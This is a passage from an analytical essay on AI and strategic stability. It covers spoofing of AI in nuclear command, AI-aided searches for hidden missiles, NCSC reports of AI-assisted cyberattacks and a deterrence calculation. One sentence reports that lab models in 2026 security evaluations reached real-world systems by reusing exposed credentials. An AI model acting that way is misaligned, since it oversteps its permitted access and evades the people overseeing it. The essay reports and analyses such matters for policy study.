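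The deception that Liu feared in network defence would also threaten nuclear command if an intruder forged signals, because the fooled system might report an attack that is not happening. Ding and Jiang suggest that China and the United States consider a mutual understanding that neither will mount adversarial attacks on AI in the other's nuclear systems. This proposal is more specific than Liu's call for dialogue, but neither government could easily check that the other was complying.

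The dispute is largely about whether nuclear forces can still hide. Li Xiang and Ding and Jiang all cite an American experiment in which a program searched satellite images for Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites. Li Xiang reports that the program took 42 minutes to do what would have taken a person nearly 60 hours, and was about 90 per cent accurate. That is impressive, but the program had difficulty with camouflaged positions, and missile launchers that move and hide are even harder to find. Jia and Wang have the better case for now on whether nuclear forces can physically hide.

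Stability also depends on what governments believe. Li Xiang warns that China might put its missiles on higher alert if it lost confidence that they could stay hidden, even if the fear was exaggerated. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems. Horowitz also thinks there is too little evidence to reach an empirical conclusion, because states are at such an early stage of integrating AI into nuclear forces.

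### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which automate attacks and were originally built for testing an organisation's own defences. They combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

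The report bears out Liu's prediction about labour. The NCSC found that AI made attackers faster and more persistent and let them work on a larger scale at lower cost. But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave typical attackers no capability they had lacked. Small groups did more of what they could already do, which falls far short of sabotaging an isolated nuclear plant. Martin reports the agency as saying that AI has not made established security practices obsolete but leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect them.

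The rise also does not show that deterrence has failed. Liu, like Shen and Jiang, thought deterrence could work mainly against severe attacks with a strategic purpose, and never expected it to stop ordinary hacking.

Repeated attempts could still make more serious attacks worthwhile. In the numerical example, an attacker with a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.6 chance of exposure holds back from a single attempt. Suppose the same attacker makes five independent attempts at a cost of 5 each, and the victim retaliates at most once. The chance of at least one success rises to 67 per cent, for an expected gain of 67. The attempts cost 25 and near-certain retaliation adds almost 40, for a total of about 65, so the campaign is just worth launching. At the old cost of 20 per attempt, it would have been a clear loss. If the defender repairs flaws between attempts, as Shen and Jiang expect, later attempts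 will be less likely to succeed and the attacker may hold back.

Attribution based on shared tools can become less reliable before small groups acquire the capabilities of a state. When many unrelated groups use the same software, finding it on a victim's network is weak evidence of who put it there. The NCSC named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission.

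Machine learning may also make an intruder's purpose harder to work out. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A victim of such an intrusion might try to infer a political demand when there was none.

AI is also changing the supply of unknown software flaws, on which strategic attacks depend. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Easier discovery helps small groups find flaws that once only an intelligence service could find.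 But it also means that flaws attackers are saving for later get fixed sooner, at least on systems whose owners install updates promptly. Power stations and factories often cannot update promptly, because doing so may mean halting production.

The finding that attackers had gained no new capability may soon be outdated. In early December 2026 the NCSC announced a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*). It also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). Such attacks would confirm Liu's fear about small groups only if the attackers acted without a state's help, which investigators could establish only by identifying them.
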